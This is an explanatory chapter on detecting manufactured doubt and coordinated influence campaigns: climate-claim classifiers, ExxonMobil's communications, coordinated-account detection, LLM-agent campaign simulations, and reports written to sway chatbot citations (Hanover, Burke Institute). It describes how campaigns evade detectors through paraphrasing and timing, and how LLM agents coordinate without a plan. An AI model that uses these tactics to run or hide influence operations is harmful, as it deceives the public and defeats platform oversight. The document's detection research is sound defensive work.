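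The score depends on how the investigator codes the articles. If she codes only whether each one blames the factory, the owner's score falls from 0.86 to 0.17, because 39 of his 40 articles excuse it. The defence lawyer's approach should produce a high score for explanations and a low score for blame. She also has to use the same list of explanations for every publisher, because a publisher who divides articles evenly between two explanations scores 1 on a list of two but only 0.20 on a list of thirty.

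The explanations must also be rivals, meaning that they can't all be true at once. Heat and farm runoff don't qualify, because they could kill fish together. Ramsay and Robertshaw sorted their narratives into eight groups, such as Novichok, geopolitics and the Russian response. Applied to the 1,587 times a narrative appeared, the formula gives 0.80. Because these groups are topics rather than rival explanations, the high score shows only that the outlets covered several topics and isn't evidence of confusion.

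The number of explanations also doesn't show how many people read them. After a second Novichok poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) identified twelve narratives, some of them plainly contradictory. Articles about the case drew more than 200,000 likes and shares in the first week. Only 16,000 of these went to articles from RT and Sputnik, while more than half went to the BBC's.

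### Software that recognises claims

Coding hundreds of articles by hand is slow, so researchers have trained software to recognise the claims in them. Most of this work concerns climate change. For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs had published since 1998. They sorted the claims into five broad categories: warming is not happening, humans are not causing it, it will not be bad, solutions will not work, and climate science or its supporters are unreliable. Coders labelled 87,178 paragraphs, and a model trained on their labels classified about 4.6 million.

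The think tanks mostly attacked climate policies and their supporters, and after 2008 policy became their main target. In the spring of 2009, as the House of Representatives prepared to vote on a bill to limit emissions, over 40 percent of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies are harmful. This looks like an effort to influence the vote, which is persuasion, though sincere opponents of the bill would also have written most about it then.

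Coan and colleagues also had funding records for 14 of the think tanks. Those that received a larger share of their money from ten leading conservative donors devoted a larger share of their claims to attacking climate science and its supporters, and a smaller share to attacking solutions. The three correlations they report are not independent evidence, because each think tank's shares of claims add up to one. When one share rises, another has to fall, so the three slopes (0.403, 0.205 and −0.608) add up to exactly zero. The donors may also have chosen think tanks that already held these views.

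Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, built a newer classifier by adapting a small language model to find contrarian claims in speeches to the US Congress. At the most detailed level of their list of claims, about 87 percent of its labels were correct, and it found about 85 percent of the claims present. A much larger general-purpose model did slightly better, at roughly ten times the cost.

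A model of this kind is accurate enough to show what people are claiming, but not why. Coan and colleagues state that no such model can detect misinformation on its own. Their example is the sentence "climate models are uncertain", which either a climate modeller or a lobbyist could write. The sentence is true, and it misleads only when someone concludes from it that climate science can't be trusted.

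A classifier may also do badly on text unlike its training material. The 2021 model was trained only on text from think tanks and contrarian blogs, so nobody knew how well it could tell contrarian tweets from mainstream ones. *Augmented CARDS* (2024) therefore added a first step that separates the two before the model sorts the claims. A new subject also needs a new list of claims, which takes experts a long time to write. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) describes a system that may reduce this work because it uses narrative summaries it generates without seeing the experts' labels.

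Classifiers could be more useful for detecting attempts to confuse people if researchers counted the contradictions within each publisher's output. A think tank that claims in March that the planet isn't warming and in April that the warming is natural has contradicted itself. If researchers only add up the claims of 20 think tanks, they can't distinguish this from two think tanks disagreeing with each other.

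### What a company wrote in private and in public

Published text can show that a company expressed doubt, but not whether its staff shared it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) investigated this by comparing 187 of the oil company's documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, from *The New York Times*. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both or took no position. The two researchers separately coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them.

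They also needed a rule for when to count doubt as honest, since scientists had good reason to be unsure in 1980. They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible up to 1995, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, first reached each conclusion.

Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed publications and 80 percent of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. A 1997 advertorial argued that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

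The figure for internal papers depends on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without it, 61 percent of those papers both acknowledged and doubted climate change, and only 17 percent acknowledged it without expressing doubt. Nearly all of them date from before 1990, whereas the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. So the comparison with the peer-reviewed publications is stronger, because in the late 1990s and early 2000s the company's scientists were publishing work that conflicted with what the company told newspaper readers in its advertisements.

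Vijay Swarup, a vice president at ExxonMobil, replied for the company in 2020. *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, published by Inside Climate News, whose own reporting on the company is part of the dispute, describes his three main criticisms. He argued that Mobil's advertisements could not contradict Exxon's research because the two were separate companies until 1999. He said the researchers had examined only a small part of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had put together. He also said that a review commissioned by ExxonMobil had questioned their method.

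Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that at most 4 percent of the advertorials took a position on climate change, so any relevant sample had to be small. They also revealed that ExxonMobil had paid the reviewer, which Swarup had not disclosed. (A Rockefeller foundation had helped to pay for their own 2017 study.)

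The point about separate companies was fair, and it led to better evidence. Supran and Oreskes had labelled each advertorial with the right company, but that didn't show what Mobil knew. They then presented a 1983 Mobil report which warned that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, and that public concern might lead to restrictions on those fuels. In *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'* (2020), they analysed 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public, and that the merged company had continued to do so.

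Later work also indicates what Exxon knew. Supran testified to the Senate Budget Committee that 63 to 83 percent of the warming projections made by the company's scientists from 1977 to 2003 had proved accurate, depending on the measure.

All this makes it hard to believe that the advertisements expressed the honest opinion of the companies' scientists, but it doesn't fully settle whether the aim was to confuse people or to persuade them. The 1997 advertorial did both, using doubt about the science to argue against an agreement to cut emissions.

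### Telling a campaign from honest disagreement

In their reply, Supran and Oreskes also described Swarup's criticism as a "familiar tactic" for creating doubt. They may be right about his motives, but an investigator can't treat questioning a study's method as itself a sign of manufactured doubt, because then nobody could defend themselves against the accusation without seeming to confirm it.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann develop a broader version of this worry in their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that nobody has a reliable way to separate bad-faith dissent from dissent that helps science, so attempts to discredit or silence harmful dissenters will also harm honest ones and discourage others from speaking up. They also think such attempts address the wrong problem, since people often reject a policy because they distrust scientists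 or have different values, and removing the dissenters would change neither.

This is a strong argument against policing dissent, but a weaker one against investigating who organises and pays for it, because an investigation doesn't require anyone to be silenced. The sceptical scientists whom John Hill's staff found for the cigarette companies could have written the same articles without him, so testing the articles could not have revealed his part in the campaign. A finding about a campaign's aim should therefore concern the organiser, and leave open whether the people promoted were sincere.

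Breaking news causes a similar problem, because honest reporters also pass on conflicting accounts when nobody yet knows what happened. Suppose that one in ten outlets covering an event is running a confusion campaign, and that in the first week 80 percent of campaign outlets and 60 percent of honest outlets publish four incompatible explanations. Publishing all four then raises the probability that an outlet is running a campaign only from 10 to 13 percent. Suppose also that a month after tests have ruled out three of the explanations, 70 percent of campaign outlets still promote all four, compared with 5 percent of honest outlets. An outlet that still promotes all four then has a 61 percent chance of running a campaign.

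These percentages are invented, and an investigator can get real ones only from comparison groups. The most obvious is other outlets that covered the same event in the same weeks. Ramsay and Robertshaw counted narratives only in RT and Sputnik, so their study doesn't show how many a similar sample of British newspapers would have contained. Another comparison is the same outlet's coverage of a similar event in which its owner has no stake, such as a poisoning that nobody blames on Russia. This would show whether the outlet publishes strange theories even when its owner has nothing to gain. For a scientific dispute, the investigator could compare funded critics with researchers who work on the same question without industry money, and check whether both groups respond to new results.

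Even a large difference from the comparison group is evidence about behaviour, so evidence about purpose usually has to come from elsewhere. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) recommend gathering several kinds of evidence instead of relying on a single indicator. One kind is concealment, such as hiding who controls an account, though they add that people living under repressive governments may have good reason to hide their identities.

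Leaked instructions are the best evidence, especially if they state the aim, as Fred Panzer's memo about the tobacco industry's "holding strategy" did. The Zhanggong emails were less explicit, which is partly why the purpose of those posts is still uncertain. Internal research can show that an organisation didn't believe what it published, which rules out an honest mistake but not an attempt to persuade. Funding records show who had an interest in the result and how much they paid, but people also give money to causes they believe in.

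Without any of these, an investigator can still report that an outlet kept publishing incompatible explanations for a month after tests had ruled out most of them, and that comparable outlets stopped. She should not add that the outlet meant to confuse people.

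## Detecting coordinated accounts when every message is worded differently

An investigator can see that someone keeps promoting incompatible explanations only if she knows which articles are his. On social media, the factory owner could divide his thirty explanations for the dead fish among thirty accounts, each appearing to belong to a resident with one sincere opinion. She would have to find out that the accounts are connected before she could measure his output. Researchers usually try to do this by looking for accounts that behave more alike than unrelated accounts would.

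### The standard procedure

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general procedure that many later detectors follow. They assume that genuine users act fairly independently of each other. The investigator chooses a trace, something coordinated accounts might share, such as the links, hashtags or images they post, the wording of their messages, the times they are active or the names they use. She excludes accounts with too little activity to judge.

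In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues looked for Facebook pages, groups and public profiles that shared links to the same political news stories within a very short time of each other before the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019. Some of those they found presented themselves as entertainment. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide whether a story is false.

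The investigator then records which accounts left which traces and gives rare traces more weight. Two accounts that link to the same obscure blog may have more in common than two that link to the BBC's front page. A common method is to multiply the number of times an account shared a link by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is how many of them shared the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 shared gets a weight of 0.69, and one that ten shared gets 6.91.

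Each account now has a list of weights, one for each trace. The usual way to compare two accounts is cosine similarity,

sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²),

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two accounts' weights for trace *i*. The result is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if their lists match. Suppose that Anna and Ben each shared the popular link and the same rare one, once each. Their similarity is 1. Carl shared the popular link and a different rare one, so his similarity to Anna is 0.69² / (0.69² + 6.91²), or about 0.01. Without the weights it would have been 0.5.

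Accounts can also behave similarly by chance, and Pacheco and colleagues left a formal test of this to future work. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) introduced such a test for timing in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*. When two accounts had acted on the same thing, such as by reposting the same message, the researchers measured the average gap between their actions. They then redrew the timings at random 100 times and counted how often the random gap was at least as short as the observed one.

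The result depends on what "at random" means. Iannucci and colleagues applied four baselines to 26 known influence operations, taking each kind of trace separately. The loosest baseline preserved only the overall period of activity. Another preserved each account's daily routine, so that two people who both post after work would not look coordinated. A third preserved the surge of interest in each item, to allow for people who react quickly to the same news. The researchers calculated that detection should have been easy in 84 percent of cases under the loosest baseline, but in only 36 percent under the one that allowed for surges of interest.

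Next the investigator cuts the weak links between accounts. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of links. She then looks for clusters, for example by grouping accounts that are still connected, directly or through others. Finally, she reads what each cluster posted. When Pacheco and colleagues searched for people inflating the price of cryptocurrencies, they read the posts and found that some dense clusters were doing this and others were sending spam or advertising.

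Reading the posts is essential because a dense cluster alone is not evidence of coordination. Under the daily-routine baseline, Iannucci and colleagues calculated that detection was impossible in 51 cases. In 47 of them, a group was still denser than chance by a standard significance test, but it typically contained almost none of the operation's accounts.

Small groups are especially hard to find. Let *p* be the probability that chance would bring two accounts' actions as close together as they were. For a small group of *k* coordinated accounts among *n*, one of the fast tests that Iannucci and colleagues studied works roughly when

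μ > √*n* / (*k* − 1),

where μ is the average of −ln *p* − 1 over all pairs in the group. With 101 coordinated accounts among 10,000, μ must exceed 1, which means that a typical pair's timing would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 11 accounts μ must exceed 10, or about one time in 60,000.

### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are coordinated, and that a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 900 coordinated accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right. A reviewer taking five minutes per account would need more than 900 hours to check them all.

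For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.09 percent. Investigators therefore cut many weak links, even though they lose some coordinated accounts. They can also require evidence from a second trace. If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag 810 coordinated accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 89 percent of the shared flags would be right. But the mistakes probably aren't independent. Football fans, for example, share the same links and post at the same moments, so both detectors could easily flag them.

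### What rewording removes

Copied text used to be among the easiest traces of coordination to find. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues already expected campaigns to paraphrase their messages with a language model, which then meant GPT-2. One account might write "Fish die in that river every hot summer" and another "Warm water holds less oxygen, so nobody should be surprised". Both accounts blame hot weather for the dead fish, but their messages have no words in common, so software that looks for copies or counts shared words would not connect them. If one message were translated into Polish, many human readers would miss the connection too.

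Software can compare meanings instead. A sentence-embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The investigator can measure how similar two lists are with the cosine formula. This works well against a campaign that repeats one message, but less well against a confusion campaign. The factory owner's accounts variously blame heat, disease and farm runoff, so their posts might resemble each other only in being about dead fish, as stories in the local newspapers also are.

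Whether other traces survive depends on how hard they are for a campaign to remove. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls timing "trivially easy to change" and looks instead for regular patterns in how fast and how often pages share links. Posting volume is no more reliable. In a simulation in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), posting frequency alone separated coordinated accounts from normal ones no better than guessing.

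A campaign can change its wording more easily than its targets. A hashtag or a reply puts a message in front of a particular audience, so a campaign that stops using the same ones loses readers. Pacheco and colleagues therefore looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts in tweets from around the 2018 American midterm elections.

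An account's history is probably the hardest thing to fake, since an account with years of ordinary posts takes years to make or money to buy. Investigators can look for accounts that were created seconds apart, that reappear in one campaign after another, or that have shared a user name. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 Twitter accounts that had used the same user name within five days, perhaps to continue using a banned persona.

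In theory, combining *M* independent, equally strong traces of a group divides the signal needed from each by √*M*. The gain was smaller in the 26 operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied, because different parts of an operation often left different traces. When they pooled all seven kinds of trace, at most 22 percent of the accounts in the typical flagged group belonged to the operation.

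### A test with known campaigns

Researchers can rarely measure how well a detector works on paraphrased messages, because they seldom know which accounts on a real platform are coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem in *TeleTwin* by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's messages. The messages were posted between March and August 2025, and a fifth of them were about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

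They also simulated part of this network. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, played 100 of the channels. It received each channel's description and eight of its real posts, and a program set how often and at what hours the channel posted, all based on data from March to May. Asking the model to forward a certain share of messages didn't work, because small changes in the prompt moved the share between 2 and 24 percent, when the real figure was about 10. So the program fixed the number of forwards and the model chose which messages to forward. Another 20 channels, run by governments and state media, repeated their real messages, which brought the news into the simulation.

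The researchers then ran the simulation for June to August, a period that included the Iran–Israel war in June. They did not tell the simulated channels that a war had begun, but the channels' daily number of posts about the conflict followed the real number fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model without a language model. However, on the first day of the war, simulated posts about the conflict rose to only 2.2 times the previous week's level, while real posts rose to 10.6 times.

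For the main test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to the real Telegram data. Most had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and usually four that pushed a fictional claim, for example that a relief group was diverting aid convoys. The channels copied the claim, paraphrased it, wrote it in English and Russian, or restated it in the voice each had borrowed. They posted within five minutes of each other or spread their posts over six hours.

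Five detectors looked for identical text, identical links, matching times, similar words and similar meanings. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Campaign | Identical text | Links | Times | Words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
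| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, vague claim once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voices, spread out, vague claim once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

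Searching for identical text failed completely when the messages were paraphrased. Scores below 0.5 mean that the campaign channels looked less suspicious than ordinary ones, which sometimes publish the same text as each other. Similar words remained a useful clue, probably because most of the claims contained distinctive invented names. Splitting the campaign between two languages didn't remove this clue, because each channel still had four others writing in its own language.

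Comparing meanings worked perfectly until the campaigns became quiet. The detector still scored 0.94 or 0.87, but on average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to a campaign. To catch eight of the ten channels in the quiet campaign that used its own voices, it also had to flag 16.6 percent of the ordinary channels, or about 30, so roughly four out of five flags would be wrong.

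The detector wrongly flagged 27 percent of the channels aligned with Iran and 30 percent of those offering "alternative geopolitics", but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small (there were eight Israeli channels), but the difference may arise because channels that relay the same agencies or echo each other already publish similar messages. A platform that acted on such flags without reviewing them would silence some political communities more than others.

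Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside the simulation, where every detector failed. The search for similar meanings scored only 0.57 to 0.61, mainly because the simulated channels all sounded alike. By the detector's measure, the median ordinary channel was about 40 times more similar to its neighbours than in the real data. A smaller reason is that the campaign's channels diluted its claims with about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. The claims still made up about 8 percent of their posts, close to the 9 percent in the quiet campaigns that the detector had ranked much better in real data.

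So a simulation written by one language model is a poor place to test this kind of detector. Coordinated accounts could become harder to detect on real platforms for the same reason if ordinary users have language models write more of their posts, though nobody has measured how far this has gone. The tests also leave out the factory owner's method, in which each account promotes a different explanation. Every campaign tested had its channels repeat a shared claim, and scores might be much lower without one.

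### AI agents that coordinate without a plan

A campaign run by AI agents (language models that choose their own actions) might not need anyone to organise it. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary agents and ten campaign agents that had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. They ran three versions of the simulation, three times each. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also periodically discussed and voted on strategy.

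| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. But most of the coordination occurred even when agents didn't know their teammates. Those agents directed 82 percent of their re-shares to teammates, who made up only nine of the 49 other agents. Teammates had the same instructions and a hashtag that nobody else knew at first, which probably made it easy for them to find and support each other.

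If real campaigns work like this, there may be no schedule or list of talking points to leak, only an instruction that states the goal. The agents would still leave traces, since their posts and re-shares in the experiment were much more alike than those of ordinary agents. But their task was to spread one message and one hashtag, and hiding was not part of it. An operator could give each agent a different explanation to promote, and this experiment doesn't show how similar the agents would look then.

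### Crude copying on Japanese X

Many real networks still don't reword their messages. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied X accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese but whose posts X had classified as Japanese. They looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. They found 734,173 such accounts, which made about 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026.

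Even here, exact matching would have missed many posts. The most common message appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them were identical before the researchers removed emoji, links, user names and spaces. The accounts were also disposable. They were created a median of 8.9 seconds apart, and the median time between an account's first and last post was less than two days. X had suspended 97 percent of them by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22 percent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. The higher suspension rate supports the method but doesn't prove it right, because X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts.

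Political claims made up 0.038 percent of the posts. About 30 percent had no recoverable message, 24 percent concerned everyday topics such as the weather, and 23 percent asked for money or offered ways to make it. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts. Its agreement with human coders was only moderate, but using the human labels would have lowered the political share only slightly, to 0.035 percent.

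An investigator who knew about the Chinese government's distraction posts could easily mistake a surge in such a network's activity for another attempt to bury bad news. On 13 November 2024, the number of coordinated posts jumped, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Only three of 207,534 coordinated text posts from the period contained words about the attack. Terms connected with X's payments to users were seven times as common as in other Chinese-language accounts' posts, and X had changed its payment rules on 8 November. Ichikawa and colleagues don't claim that the new rules caused the surge. Other Chinese-language accounts also became about seven times as active on the day of the surge, so a change in how X classified posts might explain part of it.

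The study cannot show what share of all coordination is crude or commercial, because its method can find only repeated text. It would miss a political campaign that paraphrased every message or wrote mainly in Japanese.

### How tests flatter detectors

Researchers usually get their ground truth from accounts that a platform has already removed, except in experiments like TeleTwin. These accounts may be too easy to detect. Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest baselines, which didn't account for daily routines or viral news, were the best at recovering the known operations. This suggests that the accounts weren't trying to blend in, perhaps because platforms had caught only the careless ones. The way researchers collected ordinary accounts for comparison may also have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

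The mix of accounts in a test also affects how often the accounts a detector flags are actually coordinated. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) sensibly tests detectors on campaigns that were not in their training data, but reports scores on balanced test sets. If half the accounts in a test were coordinated, about 99 percent of those flagged by the detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be coordinated, compared with about 8 percent on the platform with a million accounts.

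Random splits can inflate scores further. If a researcher trains a detector on a random 80 percent of a campaign's accounts and tests it on the rest, it may learn only that campaign's favourite hashtags. In the related field of computer intrusion detection, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that random splits also put future behaviour into the training data, which no detector would have in real use. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* avoids this by training on earlier campaigns and testing on later ones. This matters because tactics can change. In that paper's data, Chinese and Iranian campaigns made little use of near-simultaneous link sharing in 2019 but did use it in 2020 and 2021.

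Researchers outside the platforms also lack useful data. For example, they cannot check whether several accounts log in from one device, as a platform can. Telegram publishes no information about the channels it removes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in Twitter's data. If Ben retweets Anna and Carl then retweets the message through Ben, the data show both men retweeting Anna directly. Researchers have to guess the real path from who follows whom.

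### Fans, activists and customers

Di Marco and colleagues call the accounts in their British election data coordinated, but they don't call them inauthentic because they couldn't establish which were genuine. Few of the traces used in the standard procedure can show that an account is fake.

Genuine people often coordinate, or appear to. Giglietto and colleagues note that fans have organised to push hashtags into Twitter's trending topics since at least 2011, and activists use the same methods. When an airline cancels flights, its customers may all complain to it within an hour without organising. Readers who press the share button on a news site can post identical messages without knowing about each other.

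Even very fast sharing can have an innocent explanation. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread* examines Facebook posts about Stella Immanuel, a doctor at the centre of a dispute over COVID-19 misinformation. It identifies 1,390 pages, groups and profiles connected by sharing the same links within 71 seconds of each other. According to the study, these connections do not necessarily show explicit coordination, since highly mobilised communities that watch each other and the news closely could also produce them.

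Finding a group of coordinated accounts doesn't reveal its aim. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 midterms had 404 accounts, which posted the same hashtags in the same order. The accounts were calling for stricter gun laws through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence.

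## Measuring floods of documents and their effect on search and chatbots

Software that looks for coordinated accounts works by comparing accounts, so it has nothing to compare when one organisation posts a hundred reports on its own website, places articles in an online journal, or sends comments to a regulator. Many people never see such documents on social media but find them through a search engine or a chatbot that summarises web results. An investigator therefore has to start from the questions people ask and measure how much of the available material comes from one source.

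A source's *supply share* is the percentage of all documents on a question that it published. Its *retrieval share* is the percentage of search results or chatbot answers on that question in which it appears. *Reviewing time* is the number of hours other people need to read and check its documents.

Suppose the web holds 40 articles about the dead fish in the river and the factory owner adds 60. His supply share is 60 percent. If a chatbot cites him in 12 of 100 answers, his retrieval share is 12 percent. If an inspector needs half an hour to check each article, his 60 articles take her 30 hours. These numbers need not rise together, since search engines might ignore all 60 articles while the inspector still has to read them.

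### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing unsigned reports about Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism. It posted 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, between 6 and 14 August, according to a Guardian investigation described in *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026). Most of the titles were questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel was starving the people of Gaza.

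Piro, a New York media company, distributes the reports. It works for the German arm of the French advertising group Havas, which acts for the Israeli government's advertising agency. American law requires people who do such work for a foreign government to register and file what they distribute, so Piro sends the reports to the Justice Department. Porath writes that the site at first claimed to have no outside funding. But the copy of Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) that the department received on 7 August has a notice at the bottom naming Piro, Havas and the Israeli agency.

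The Jerusalem Post (2026) found two work orders in Piro's filings. The first was for $900,000, much of it for video, and the second was for $100,000 to produce "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content". The filings don't show that either sum was for Hanover alone. If the smaller order paid only for the first 124 reports, each cost about $800, compared with the $64,000 that the Council for Tobacco Research spent on some of its papers.

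Language models probably wrote most of the text. For Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), reporters ran 12 randomly chosen reports through GPTZero, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. GPTZero flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, a rival detector, Pangram, classified everything in three reports except the bibliographies as AI-written.

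The site also seems to have been built for chatbots to read. It has a file that makes its pages easier for language models to process, and Piro sells a service for changing how chatbots describe a client. Such services are called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, which gets websites to the top of search results. However, Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* notes that Piro's filings do not mention influencing language models.

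ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both cited Hanover's reports when Politico's reporters asked neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, according to CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026). When The Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli army was the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it and Grok used no sources. The Post's question was almost the same as the title of a Hanover report, which gave the site its best chance of appearing. Politis reports Politico's caution that such citations don't prove that anyone trained a model on the reports or that chatbots' answers changed overall.

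Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, told Politico that his firm publishes "accurate, sourced facts" so that people can check false claims about Israel against them. The institute calls itself government-funded and says it does not claim to be independent. It does not name its researchers, saying that findings should be judged by their sources and that the subject attracts harassment.

Some evidence supports this defence. In one filed report, the Hanover Institute (2026) examined 123 search results about the antisemitic myth of a secret financial cabal and counted 117 that debunked it or answered factually. Responsible Statecraft found that another report undercuts Benjamin Netanyahu's claim that foreign money in universities explains antisemitism there. But a selection of accurate statements can still mislead, and Porath says the framing consistently weakened criticism of Israel.

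Some of the reports do use doubt. One questions a UNICEF figure for damage to Gaza's water system, and another argues that a seventh organisation reaching the same conclusion as six others adds nothing new. These doubts all help the same side, so the case is good evidence of what volume can achieve but not of an aim to confuse.

### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute filled its website mostly with other people's work. It describes itself as an expert community based in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it says very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the accounts' operators generated posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told ChatGPT to remove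 any sign of Russian origin.

OpenAI's investigators then checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found 34 of them elsewhere online. A migration paper from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The listed experts also included people who had died before the institute was founded, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. He noticed that after OpenAI's report someone replaced the food scientist's name with a real author's, which is a good reason to save copies of pages before publishing anything about them.

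The institute rejects the accusation, saying that other people citing its work or its index is not evidence of coordination, funding or a shared purpose. That is true in general, and OpenAI says it cannot determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the institute or to several people in Israel who may have represented it. The website claimed that UNICEF was a partner of the institute, but UNICEF denied this, and the institute's statement did not address the denial, according to Jessica Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

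This campaign also promoted a position, praising Russia and criticizing Western governments. It copied articles to make the institute look respectable. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached few people, and nobody has reported how often chatbots cite the site.

### What AI-text detectors can establish

A program like GPTZero would probably pass most of the Burke Institute's copied articles, since academics wrote them, and flag nearly all of Hanover's reports, even though it was the Burke articles that had false names on them.

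AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 percent of 91 essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. Newer commercial programs do much better. In a 2025 comparison, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram's rates of false alarms and of missed AI text were both close to zero.

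A detector with a low error rate can support a conclusion about a whole website, but it is a poor basis for rejecting individual documents. If GPTZero was right about all 12 Hanover reports, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that AI wrote at least 78 percent of the collection, because with a smaller share, all 12 would be AI-written less than one time in twenty (0.78¹² is about 0.05). But if a regulator received 20,000 comments from real people and discarded everything flagged by a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would discard about 200 of them, and perhaps many more if the commenters wrote in a second language.

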